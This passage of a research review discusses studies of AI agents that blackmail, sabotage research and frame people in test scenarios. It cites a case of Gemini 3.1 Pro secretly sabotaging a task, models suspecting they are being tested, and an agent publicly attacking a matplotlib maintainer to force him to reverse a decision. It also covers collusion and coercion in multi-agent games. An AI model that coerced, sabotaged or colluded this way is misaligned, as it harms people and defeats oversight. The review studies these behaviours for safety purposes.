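Disposition is fairly easy to change. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour of Anthropic's own models mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools and took no actions. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

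Kutasov and colleagues then compared remedies by averaging misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training a model on examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

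According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models have stopped blackmailing in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. That is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than for later models, because Anthropic had trained those two on scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Models trained on newer text may have read about the test, which weakens the evidence for them in a different way.

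Newer work also shows how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can complicate a result. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each on a research task they might object to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the task in 11 runs, and ten of the other models never did. Gemini also said in 12 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model. It sabotaged the task at about the same rate in its other runs, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspicion played a part.

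How researchers define blackmail also matters. The scoring rules in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) count a response only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will release personal information unless they comply. Telling other people the secret doesn't count. This definition is sensible, but it leaves out coercion that involves no bargaining. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It made no conditional offer, so the attack wouldn't count as blackmail under these rules.

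Clifton most feared threats that fail and are then carried out. The blackmail tests make this concern more realistic, because they show that models will sometimes make threats without being asked to. But each test is scored as soon as the model sends its message, so the tests don't show how often models would carry out a threat if the person refused. The threats in the tests are also aimed at a person, whereas Clifton was mainly concerned with AI systems threatening one another.

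### Training cooperation and checking for harm

The models in the pricing and blackmail experiments had no special training in cooperation. Their behaviour therefore can't show whether such training makes agents more coercive or collusive as a by-product, which was the original worry.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer. It trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on social dilemmas using a method called Advantage Alignment, and repeated the training with eight random seeds. The trained agents cooperated with one another and defected against an agent that always defects. In a bargaining game, they also avoided being exploited by agents trained with a more ordinary method.

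The agents also cooperated with an agent that always cooperates, even though they could have earned more in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting against it. This is the best evidence here that agents can learn to cooperate and protect themselves without learning to exploit weaker agents, at least in games this simple.

The dilemma games had no outsiders, so only the players could be harmed. An agent that cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors is also an ideal member of a cartel. To test whether training makes agents more likely to collude, researchers could put the trained and untrained versions of the model into the pricing market that Fish and colleagues used. If the trained agents charged more than the untrained ones, training in cooperation would have made them better at collusion. If they cooperated in the dilemmas but priced competitively, they would have learned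 to distinguish the two situations.

Some tests already have parts of this design. *Welfare Diplomacy* proposes that the best outcomes for everyone in a test game should require little betrayal or collusion at other players' expense, so that agents are less likely to score well through either. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers agents a secret channel or hint, tells them that it is unfair to the other players and lets them decline. In Cleanup, one of its two games, players must also maintain a shared environment, so an agent can cooperate with the whole group and still collude with one member.

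*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that using measurements of cooperativeness to improve AI systems may be "dual-use", and that it is still unclear how to make sure such work mostly helps good causes. It adds that others might easily exploit a system that always cooperates. Conitzer and Oesterheld see a benefit in this dual use, because researchers who learn when AI systems cooperate can also use that knowledge to prevent unwanted cooperation.

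The missing experiment on coercion would train agents to understand, communicate with and make commitments to one another, and measure how well they extort from a target before and after that training. It would have to measure skill as well as willingness, since safety training like Anthropic's could hide an improvement in skill. Training the targets too would test the hope that gains in coercive skill cancel out. Letting some targets refuse would show whether threats became more destructive even when no one gained an advantage.
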